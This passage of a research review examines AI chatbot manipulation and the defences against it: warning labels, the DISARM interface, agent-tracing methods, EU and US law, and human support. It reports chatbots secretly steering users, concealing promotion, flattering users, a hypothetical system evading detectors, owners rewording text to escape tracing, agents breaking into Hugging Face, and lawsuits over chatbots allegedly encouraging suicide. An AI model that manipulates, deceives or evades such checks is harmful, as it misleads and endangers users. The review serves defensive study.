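Warnings have failed elsewhere, for example in *Just the Facts*, the study of conspiracy beliefs. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue after randomly designating a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using an ordinary search page. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's figure only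 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people didn't mind the promotion as long as the book looked good. They also had to choose a book even if they distrusted the recommendation, whereas someone who hears that a political chatbot is one-sided can keep the opinion she already had.

### DISARM

DISARM, an experimental chat interface, gives people much more specific information during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Rogers and colleagues tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing their money towards high-risk decisions. Of the participants, 238 used DISARM and 250 used an ordinary chat window.

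DISARM puts a small tag under any chatbot reply that contains a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Opening the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, a sentence about how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary counts the tactics and aims over the whole conversation, because repeated flattery can suggest a pattern that a single flattering reply would not. In the study, a notice interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial followed. Participants could then read the explanations or ignore them.

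Participants rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim among those with the ordinary window, and 3.3 points among those with DISARM. After adjusting for topic, the difference was about 12 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Individual results varied widely in both groups, so some DISARM users' ratings must still have moved a long way.

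The tags were unusually accurate because the chatbot wrote down which tactic and aim it would use before each reply, and DISARM's interface read this plan instead of having to detect the tactics. A real user's software would have only the text. When the researchers worked from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately about which tactics 100 replies contained (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect), and an automated classifier's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

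It is unclear how well the warnings would protect users if the detector missed some tactics. If all the protection came from the individual tags, a detector that missed half the tactics might cut the benefit from 12 points to about 6. But much of the benefit may have come from the opening notice, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved persuasion with a disclosure given before the conversation. A missing tag could also do harm if users took it to mean that a reply was safe.

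The experiment couldn't measure the harm from false alarms, because every participant's chatbot was manipulative. If only 1 reply in 100 were manipulative, and a detector caught 80 per cent of those but flagged 5 per cent of honest replies, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct. Users might learn to ignore the flags, or reject good advice from an honest chatbot.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that warnings from a real classifier can help. In the study, 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example towards a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews. Without help, people followed 71.7 per cent of these steers. The figure was 53.7 per cent when a cartoon dog barked at suspicious replies and showed a short warning. Neither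 warnings that required a written answer nor a briefing beforehand had a reliable effect. These results are encouraging but not firm, because each group had only about 30 people.

A chatbot that adapts to the interface would be a harder test. The DISARM experiment's chatbot used a fixed list of 17 tactics and was not told to avoid the tags. A system that learned which phrases trigger a warning could switch to tactics outside the list, or choose true statements that all point one way. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal its promotion, fewer people noticed any steering (14.6 per cent, down from 22.3), but fewer also chose a sponsored book (40.7 per cent, down from 61.2). A detector that pushes a manipulator into subtler methods may therefore do some good even when it flags nothing, though 40.7 per cent is still nearly twice the figure for the search page.

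Smith and colleagues also tested all of DISARM's parts together, in a single session of seven to ten messages. Nobody knows which parts matter, or whether people would still read the tags after seeing them every day for a month.

### Why knowing about influence may not stop it

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always treated their actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a stronger version, which added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

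Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and find it less objective. They didn't reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The data are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one large enough to change many quarrels.

This may be because people felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot with a warning as without one, and that feeling may influence them more than any judgement about accuracy. They may also accept that flattery works on other people but doubt that it works on them. A warning might even reassure people that they have now allowed for the problem.

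A warning's effect probably also depends on whether the chatbot agrees with the person. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against people's existing views, so the warning gave them a reason to keep those views. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot agreed with people, so taking the warning seriously would have meant considering that they had behaved badly. A newcomer who fears that her colleagues dislike her may likewise find a chatbot that confirms this fear more believable than a label that casts doubt on it.

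Noticing manipulation and resisting it can also occur separately. Most people in the *AI Watchdog* experiment reported no manipulative replies, even in the group that followed fewer steers. By contrast, participants in the DISARM experiment thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics, but their plans to act on its advice changed less. They questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages and simply continued the conversation in 40.5 per cent.

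When a feedback loop is already running, even a fully effective warning may come too late, because it wouldn't change how Ruth's colleagues now see her.

### Influence that reaches the target through others

All these disclosures go to the person in the conversation. If an AI agent writes to Ruth's colleagues about her, any label or warning appears on their screens. When a colleague repeats the agent's claims at lunch, the listeners don't see the label. Ruth sees only that people have become less friendly, and an interface like DISARM on her own computer would have nothing to flag.

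Telling Ruth directly would be difficult because it would mean showing her other people's private messages. Many people also mention friends and colleagues to chatbots for good reasons, and notifying everyone they mention would be unworkable. It would be more practical to tell recipients each message's sender and purpose. A colleague who learns that an agent is writing on Colin's behalf can ask Ruth whether the claim is true. No trial appears to have tested whether warning the people around a target protects the target.

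### Tracing an agent to its owner

Ruth's colleagues may not know who is behind an agent that writes to them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify who is behind an agent that runs on a company-hosted language model. The recipient can't see the account behind the messages, and the company has the account details but can't tell which of its many sessions produced them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI.

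Under the proposal, an authorised investigator puts a distinctive mark into something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message. The mark passes from the agent to the model and into the company's logs. The investigator then tells the company what to look for and roughly when the agent read it. The company searches the sessions from those minutes and returns a list of likely accounts, without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

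If the owner isn't trying to hide, an unusual reference number is enough. The researchers recovered every such number they put into conversations. An owner who wants to hide could destroy the number by having a program reword all incoming text. In that case, the investigator uses a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a tone, a topic and a writing habit. Each feature is common, but few sessions in the same few minutes contain the whole combination.

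The table shows how often the search found the right session when the investigator had planted five such features, and how often it matched an unrelated session.

| Material the agent read | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewording | Unrelated sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Computer-security exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

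Conversations matter most for manipulation, and a determined owner could usually escape detection in them by rewording the agent's messages. Planting nine features instead of five made escape much harder. Rewording then also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which an agent needs to sound convincing. The conversations were artificial, so results could differ in real ones.

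If 10,000 other conversations were active at the time, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 150 false matches. A stricter search with nine features reduced the rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 false matches, but it found only 79 per cent of the right sessions. A match is therefore a reason to investigate and shouldn't count as proof. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies, record each request and review the result before acting.

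The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It identifies an account, but the account holder's agent may have been hijacked or badly set up. It also requires someone to suspect an agent and be able to place text where the agent will read it. Even then, the trace would show where the messages came from, and investigators would still need to hear from the colleagues to learn how the messages affected Ruth.

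### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion-recognition systems must tell the people exposed to those systems. The article also requires disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

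To show a breach of a disclosure duty, a regulator has to prove only that the required information was missing, not that anyone was harmed. But a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI and then turns Ruth against her colleagues complies with this duty. Knowing about a system's sensors may not help much either. *Sensed but Not Told* points out that people who know a system adapts to their bodily signals may still not know when or how it adapted a particular reply.

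EU rules on political advertising go further, requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, to explain the main criteria. These rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using the same approach to make chatbot operators disclose their aims and instructions.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator would have to show that the technique seriously distorted someone's behaviour, or aimed to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic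 situation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans are better suited to hidden manipulation than a labelling rule is. They cover groups as well as individuals, and harm to people other than the one whose behaviour changed. The regulator also doesn't have to prove that the company intended the harm.

Ruth's case would still be hard to prove. The chatbot's remark led her to refuse a few lunches, which isn't significant harm, and she failed her probation much later, after many people had reacted to one another. According to the Act's introductory text, it may also be impossible to presume intent to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee. The company could argue that her colleagues' behaviour was such a factor. The best reply would be evidence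 that the same pattern had occurred with many other users, because the company could then have foreseen it.

Private use is another gap, because the Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal activities. If Colin asked a chatbot at home how to keep Ruth away from the team, the Act would impose no duty on him, though the company that supplied the chatbot would still have its own duties.

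### Companion-chatbot laws in US states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties.

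California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone who is injured can sue, but has to show that a violation caused the injury.

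Other states have or are considering their own rules. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York bill that would prohibit companion chatbots from using features considered unsafe for minors. A ban on particular features could do more than a notice, because it changes what the chatbot does.

The laws in New York and California mostly require operators to give a notice or have a procedure, which is easy to check. Enforcing them doesn't require proof of manipulation, but they also don't generally forbid an AI companion to tell an adult that her friends are against her. Research on labels suggests that a reminder every three hours will do little to weaken such a claim. The crisis procedures could save lives, but they take effect only when the user shows signs in the conversation that she may harm herself.

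Both laws also apply only to certain kinds of chatbot. California's definition excludes systems used only for customer service or a business's own operations, so it might not cover an office assistant that described Ruth's colleagues to her as hostile. An agent that wrote only to her colleagues would be unlikely to count as her companion.

### Coercive control in England and Wales

Since December 2015, controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship has been a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant behaved this way repeatedly or continuously towards someone "personally connected" to them. The term includes partners, former partners and relatives, and since April 2023 they have not had to live with the defendant.

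Prosecutors must also prove that the behaviour had a serious effect, either by making the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or by causing serious alarm or distress that substantially affected their daily life. The defendant must have known, or ought to have known, that it would have such an effect.

This law covers patterns of behaviour, so prosecutors can combine acts that look minor individually. A man who tells his partner's sister to stay away, answers his partner's phone and reads her messages may be committing the offence even if no single act is a crime. If he used a chatbot or AI agent to do some of this, it would presumably still count as his behaviour.

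Hidden influence is harder to prove. If a woman believes her sister stopped calling by her own choice, she may have no reason to mention it to the police. Prosecutors would need her sister's account and her partner's messages to show that he caused the sister to stop calling. They would also have to show that the woman's distress came from his behaviour and not just from a family quarrel.

The offence doesn't apply to Colin, because he and Ruth are only colleagues. Harassment law doesn't require a personal connection, but it requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions, and Colin made only one remark. A chatbot can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to find a person responsible for what it did.

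### Lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an abusive and dependent relationship that led to his death. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case.

In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so she did not find that the chatbots had caused the death. Smith and colleagues cite a January 2026 Reuters report that the companies settled. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid a costly public trial, and we can't tell which from a settlement.

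The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. These are the two sides' accounts, not a court's findings.

Families in such cases usually argue that the company was careless or that its product was defective, and they have to prove that the carelessness or defect caused the death. Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote, which gives these families better evidence than most people who suspect manipulation have. But the logs don't show what happened at home. If a boy withdrew from his parents, the family's lawyers would have to show that the chatbot contributed to this, while the company could point to an earlier illness or an existing conflict.

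Ruth would face the same difficulty, because the company could truthfully cite her mistakes at work as the reason she failed her probation. To rebut that explanation, she would need evidence of the conversation itself and colleagues willing to describe how she changed after it.

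## Keeping independent support around a person

A lawsuit would come too late to save Ruth's probation, but an independent contact could help while the loop is still running. The outsider from the hiring meeting can correct her false belief about that meeting. Her colleagues really have become cool towards her, so he should also point out that this began after she started turning down lunch. Ruth can then see their coolness as a reaction to her own behavior, which she can change, and this should make her less wary.

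A contact can also help without knowing anything about Colin, by treating Ruth differently than she expects. If she answers him curtly but he stays friendly and asks her again next week, her wariness doesn't lead to coldness from him that would make her warier still. She also has an experience that doesn't fit what Colin told her.

Finally, a contact can offer practical help. Someone in another department could check Ruth's work so that she makes fewer mistakes while she isn't asking her own team for help. A woman with a controlling partner could be offered a spare room, a lift to an appointment or a phone he can't read. This kind of help makes the person less dependent on the manipulator, and it doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs.

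### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose that n people each estimate how welcome Ruth is in her team. They are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between their views. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from this many fully independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

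Five friends whose views have a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent sources. Three people with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3/1.2, or 2.5. More friends of the first kind would hardly help Ruth, because twenty would count as 1.23 sources and no number could count as more than 1.25.

How Ruth combines what she hears also matters. If she gives the five friends and one unconnected outsider equal weight, she has the equivalent of about 1.6 independent sources. If she treats the five friends as roughly one source and the outsider as another, she has about 2.2. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) reports a similar problem in simulations. One rule for combining scores worked best when all the sources were independent, but did worse as a correlated group grew, because it tended to ignore the independent sources.

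Correlation also makes it more likely that everyone is wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong in about one case in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determined their answers, all 14 were wrong in about one case in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, in about one in 67. Unanimous agreement among friends can therefore be much less reassuring than it seems.

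Nobody can measure r for a group of friends, but there are ways to judge whether it is high. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that people watch the same news, browse the same websites and share the same biases as those around them. When people give their opinions one after another, the first can influence the rest too much, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). It is therefore better to ask people separately, before they have discussed the matter, and to ask each of them how they know. It also helps to consider whether, if one of them were wrong, the others would be wrong for the same reason.

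The formula assumes that everyone is equally well informed. A stranger on a train is independent of Ruth's colleagues but knows nothing about them, so his opinion of the team wouldn't help her.

### Advocacy for survivors of partner abuse

The best test of independent support comes from trials with women whose partners had abused them. In the Community Advocacy Project, researchers followed 278 women leaving a shelter in the American Midwest and gave a randomly chosen group an advocate for ten weeks. The advocates were trained students who helped the women get housing, work, education, legal assistance and medical care. They worked six to eight hours a week, according to VAWnet, an online library on violence against women.

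*Using Longitudinal Data to Understand the Trajectory of Intimate Violence Over Time* (Sullivan and Bybee, 2004) reports that 76 per cent of women with advocates were abused at least once in the next two years, compared with 89 per cent of those without. This means that about one more woman stayed free of abuse during that time for every eight who had an advocate. The researchers kept in touch with 95 per cent of the women on average, according to *Reducing violence using community-based advocacy for women with abusive partners* (1999), so missing data are unlikely to explain the difference.

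Women with advocates had a lower risk of further abuse after the first six months, even if they stayed with their partners. More than a third of the women who left were abused again. Both findings are evidence against the common assumption that a woman must leave before anyone can help her.

Sullivan and Bybee think the advocates improved the women's access to resources and support, which improved the women's lives and later reduced the violence. In their data, quality of life predicted later abuse better than abuse predicted quality of life. But the researchers randomly assigned only the advocates, so something else could have affected both quality of life and abuse. The advocates also provided both company and practical help, so the trial can't show how much either would have done alone.

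Other trials are less encouraging. Cochrane's *Advocacy interventions to help women who experience intimate partner abuse* reviewed 13 trials with 2,141 women. Two trials of intensive advocacy found less severe physical abuse after 24 months (odds ratio 0.39), but not after 12 or 36 months. The reviewers rated this evidence low to very low quality. Three trials of advocacy lasting less than 12 hours, with 558 women, together found no effect on physical abuse.

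One trial in antenatal care found less emotional abuse after brief advocacy, but the reviewers found no clear evidence that intensive advocacy reduces it. This gap is important because emotional abuse is closer to manipulation than violence is. None of the results show whether advocacy stops a partner from turning a woman's friends against her.

### Treatments for loneliness

Treatments for loneliness try to change the thoughts and behavior that help keep a person lonely. Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, tested a ten-week online course that addressed social avoidance and unhelpful interpretations of social situations. They randomly assigned 243 lonely adults to take the course with support from a person, take it with automated messages, or wait.

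The course with human support reduced loneliness by 0.80 standard deviations compared with waiting. The automated version reduced it by 0.34, but that difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.60). The two groups combined also became less sensitive to rejection, but their social networks didn't grow. Participants seem to have felt better about their existing contacts, or perhaps had better conversations with them.

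About 30 per cent of the people who took the course didn't complete the final questionnaire, compared with 4 per cent of those who waited. The researchers allowed for this statistically, but the course may still look better than it was if it disappointed the people who dropped out. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* (Seewer, Skoko and colleagues, 2022), excluded people with more severe depression, a history of psychosis or acute suicidal plans. The results therefore don't apply to some of the people families worry about most.

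Loneliness treatments seem to work modestly. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) combined 280 studies and found a small to moderate effect in the first four weeks after treatment. According to a press release on Scimex, a science news site, psychological treatments had the strongest effects, and purely digital programmes tended to do less well than meeting in person.

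*What works to reduce loneliness* also found larger changes after psychological treatment (0.79 standard deviations) than after programmes that offered more social interaction (0.50) or social support (0.34). These figures compare people before and after treatment. People often join a programme when they feel especially lonely, so some of them would have improved anyway.

*Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* concludes that no treatment is best for everyone and that a programme is more likely to help if it addresses what is keeping the person lonely. This matters when someone else is causing the isolation. If a woman's partner has driven her friends away, a course on how she interprets social situations might make her feel less lonely but still leave her with nobody to contradict him. Anyone who offers her such a course should first find out whether she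 can see her friends.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

People can lose contact with others without anyone intending it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

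The table shows how the fourteen-day group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Social support | +0.10 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
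| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | Quite possibly (p = 0.08) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | Easily (p = 0.58) |

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Mood and general well-being didn't detectably change. The gap in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

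In 7.7 per cent of their written answers, people in the fourteen-day group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Someone who asks her sister for a recipe may also hear how her sister is. But 42.3 per cent of the answers described little or no change in people's social lives.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have described the improvement they expected. All of them had agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which people who depend heavily on a chatbot might refuse to do. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group. About a fifth of the fourteen-day participants who completed it had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

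The experiment can't show whether AI assistants manipulate people, because Zhao and colleagues didn't measure manipulation. They also didn't measure whether participants' beliefs about their friends became more accurate, or ask whether the extra contacts were independent of one another. More than 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment does suggest that even a harmless assistant can slightly reduce the contact through which someone might notice a problem.

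Evidence on companion chatbots is closer to Ruth's imagined case but weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The second survey measured all of this at once, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had less company. The 63 per cent who didn't return may also have differed from those who did.

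### What a friend or relative can do

A friend's first aim should be to remain someone the person can call. Demanding that the person leave her partner or delete her chatbot puts this at risk, because if she refuses, the friend has to back down or withdraw. If the manipulator has told her that her friends want to control her, the demand will seem to prove it. A short weekly message, about ordinary things as well as the friend's concerns, keeps contact open without asking her to take sides.

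Leaving can also be dangerous, as the abuse after separation in Sullivan and Bybee's study shows. *Trauma- and Violence-Informed Care* advises against assuming that leaving is safer or that every woman wants to leave. Cochrane's *A review of which advocacy interventions work to help abused women*, which drew on 98 studies, found that trust in the advocate matters and that the goals have to match the woman's own needs. It also found that support may take months to have an effect, so seeing no change after three weeks isn't a reason for a friend to give up.

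Friends can agree in advance on how to check surprising claims. Two sisters might promise that if either hears something shocking about the other, she will ring her on a number she already has before acting on it. They should agree to this on a calm day, and it should apply to both of them, so that neither feels under suspicion. If someone else reads either sister's phone, they should arrange to talk in person instead. The habit takes little effort, and it would work against a forged message from an AI agent as well as against a rumour.

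The friend should avoid becoming the new person who explains everything to her. It helps to say "I don't know" when that is true, encourage her to ask other people, and accept it when she disagrees. If she starts checking every decision with the friend, the friend can ask what she thinks before answering. Even a kind and honest friend will sometimes be wrong, and she needs someone else who can notice.

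If five worried relatives agree on what to say and then tell a person the same thing in the same words, they count as little more than one source. They will also look like a plot to someone who fears that people are plotting against her. The relatives can instead divide up practical tasks, such as who will phone on Sundays, and let each relative say what he or she has seen.

Friends can't handle serious danger alone. If the danger isn't immediate enough for the emergency services, a crisis line or a doctor can help. For partner abuse, a specialist service can assess the risk and help the woman make a safety plan. The Cochrane review of 98 studies cites two studies in which some interventions may have led abusers to increase already severe abuse. It also found that professional advocates become stressed when they feel they aren't helping enough, and need support themselves. A friend who has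 been taking calls at night for months will probably need support too.

### What a chatbot designer can do

A designer can start with questions that only another person can answer. If Ruth asks a chatbot why her colleagues have gone quiet, it can tell her that it has no way of knowing, suggest some ordinary explanations, and help her work out whom to ask and how. Zhao and colleagues call for assistants that actively support contact between people, because they don't think giving up AI altogether is practical or desirable for most people. They didn't test such an assistant, so it is unclear how much of the effect of a two-week break from AI it could achieve.

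General advice to "talk to someone close to you" can do harm, because the person closest to the user may be the one controlling them. A chatbot can ask whom the user feels safe talking to, and offer to find a professional service if they can't name anyone.

Designers can also interrupt long exchanges in which the user and the chatbot keep reinforcing the same belief. A reminder to take a break doesn't change the conversation history, so the chatbot later continues from the same mistaken text. It would be better for the chatbot to reassess the claim without seeing its earlier endorsements and tell the user plainly if it no longer supports what it said. However, a second copy of the same model is a poor independent check. If the two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, together they would count as only 1.1 independent sources.

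No trial appears to have tested whether such interruptions prevent delusions or keep relationships intact. Some would certainly reach the wrong people, such as a novelist writing a paranoid character. Because severe distortion is rare, most conversations flagged by even a good detector would probably be harmless. An interruption should therefore be minor, perhaps one frank question about the evidence, since locking users out would punish many people for harmless conversations.

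When a user is in crisis, the chatbot should help her reach a person. It can give her the number of a service that operates in her country, offer to help her write to someone she trusts, and keep responding while she makes contact. Displaying a number may not achieve much by itself. In the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's death, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help; if true, those referrals did not prevent his death. Designers could measure how often users reach a service after a referral, but they would need users' consent to follow them outside the chat. Mistaken referrals can also do harm, because someone who mentions a dark thought and immediately gets a standard crisis message may not mention it again.

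### Users with few other contacts

All these measures are hardest on people who have nobody else to talk to. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study could ask relatives and coworkers for help when the AI was unavailable. A housebound man whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot might just have talked less for two weeks. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or made people feel heard. The chatbot may be doing him some good even if it also makes him less likely to look for other company.

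It would therefore be safer to add human contact before taking the chatbot away. The chatbot could help him find a telephone befriending service or a group that meets online, then ask how the first call went. If he says he has tried and nobody answered, it should believe him and help him try somewhere else, because telling him again to see his friends would only remind him that he has none. There is some reason to involve a person early, since lonely people in Seewer and colleagues' trial benefited more from the same course when a human supported them through it.

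There is an exception when the chatbot itself is feeding someone's delusion or encouraging him to harm himself. It should stop doing this at once, even if he has nobody else, and the company should put him in touch with human help in the same conversation.
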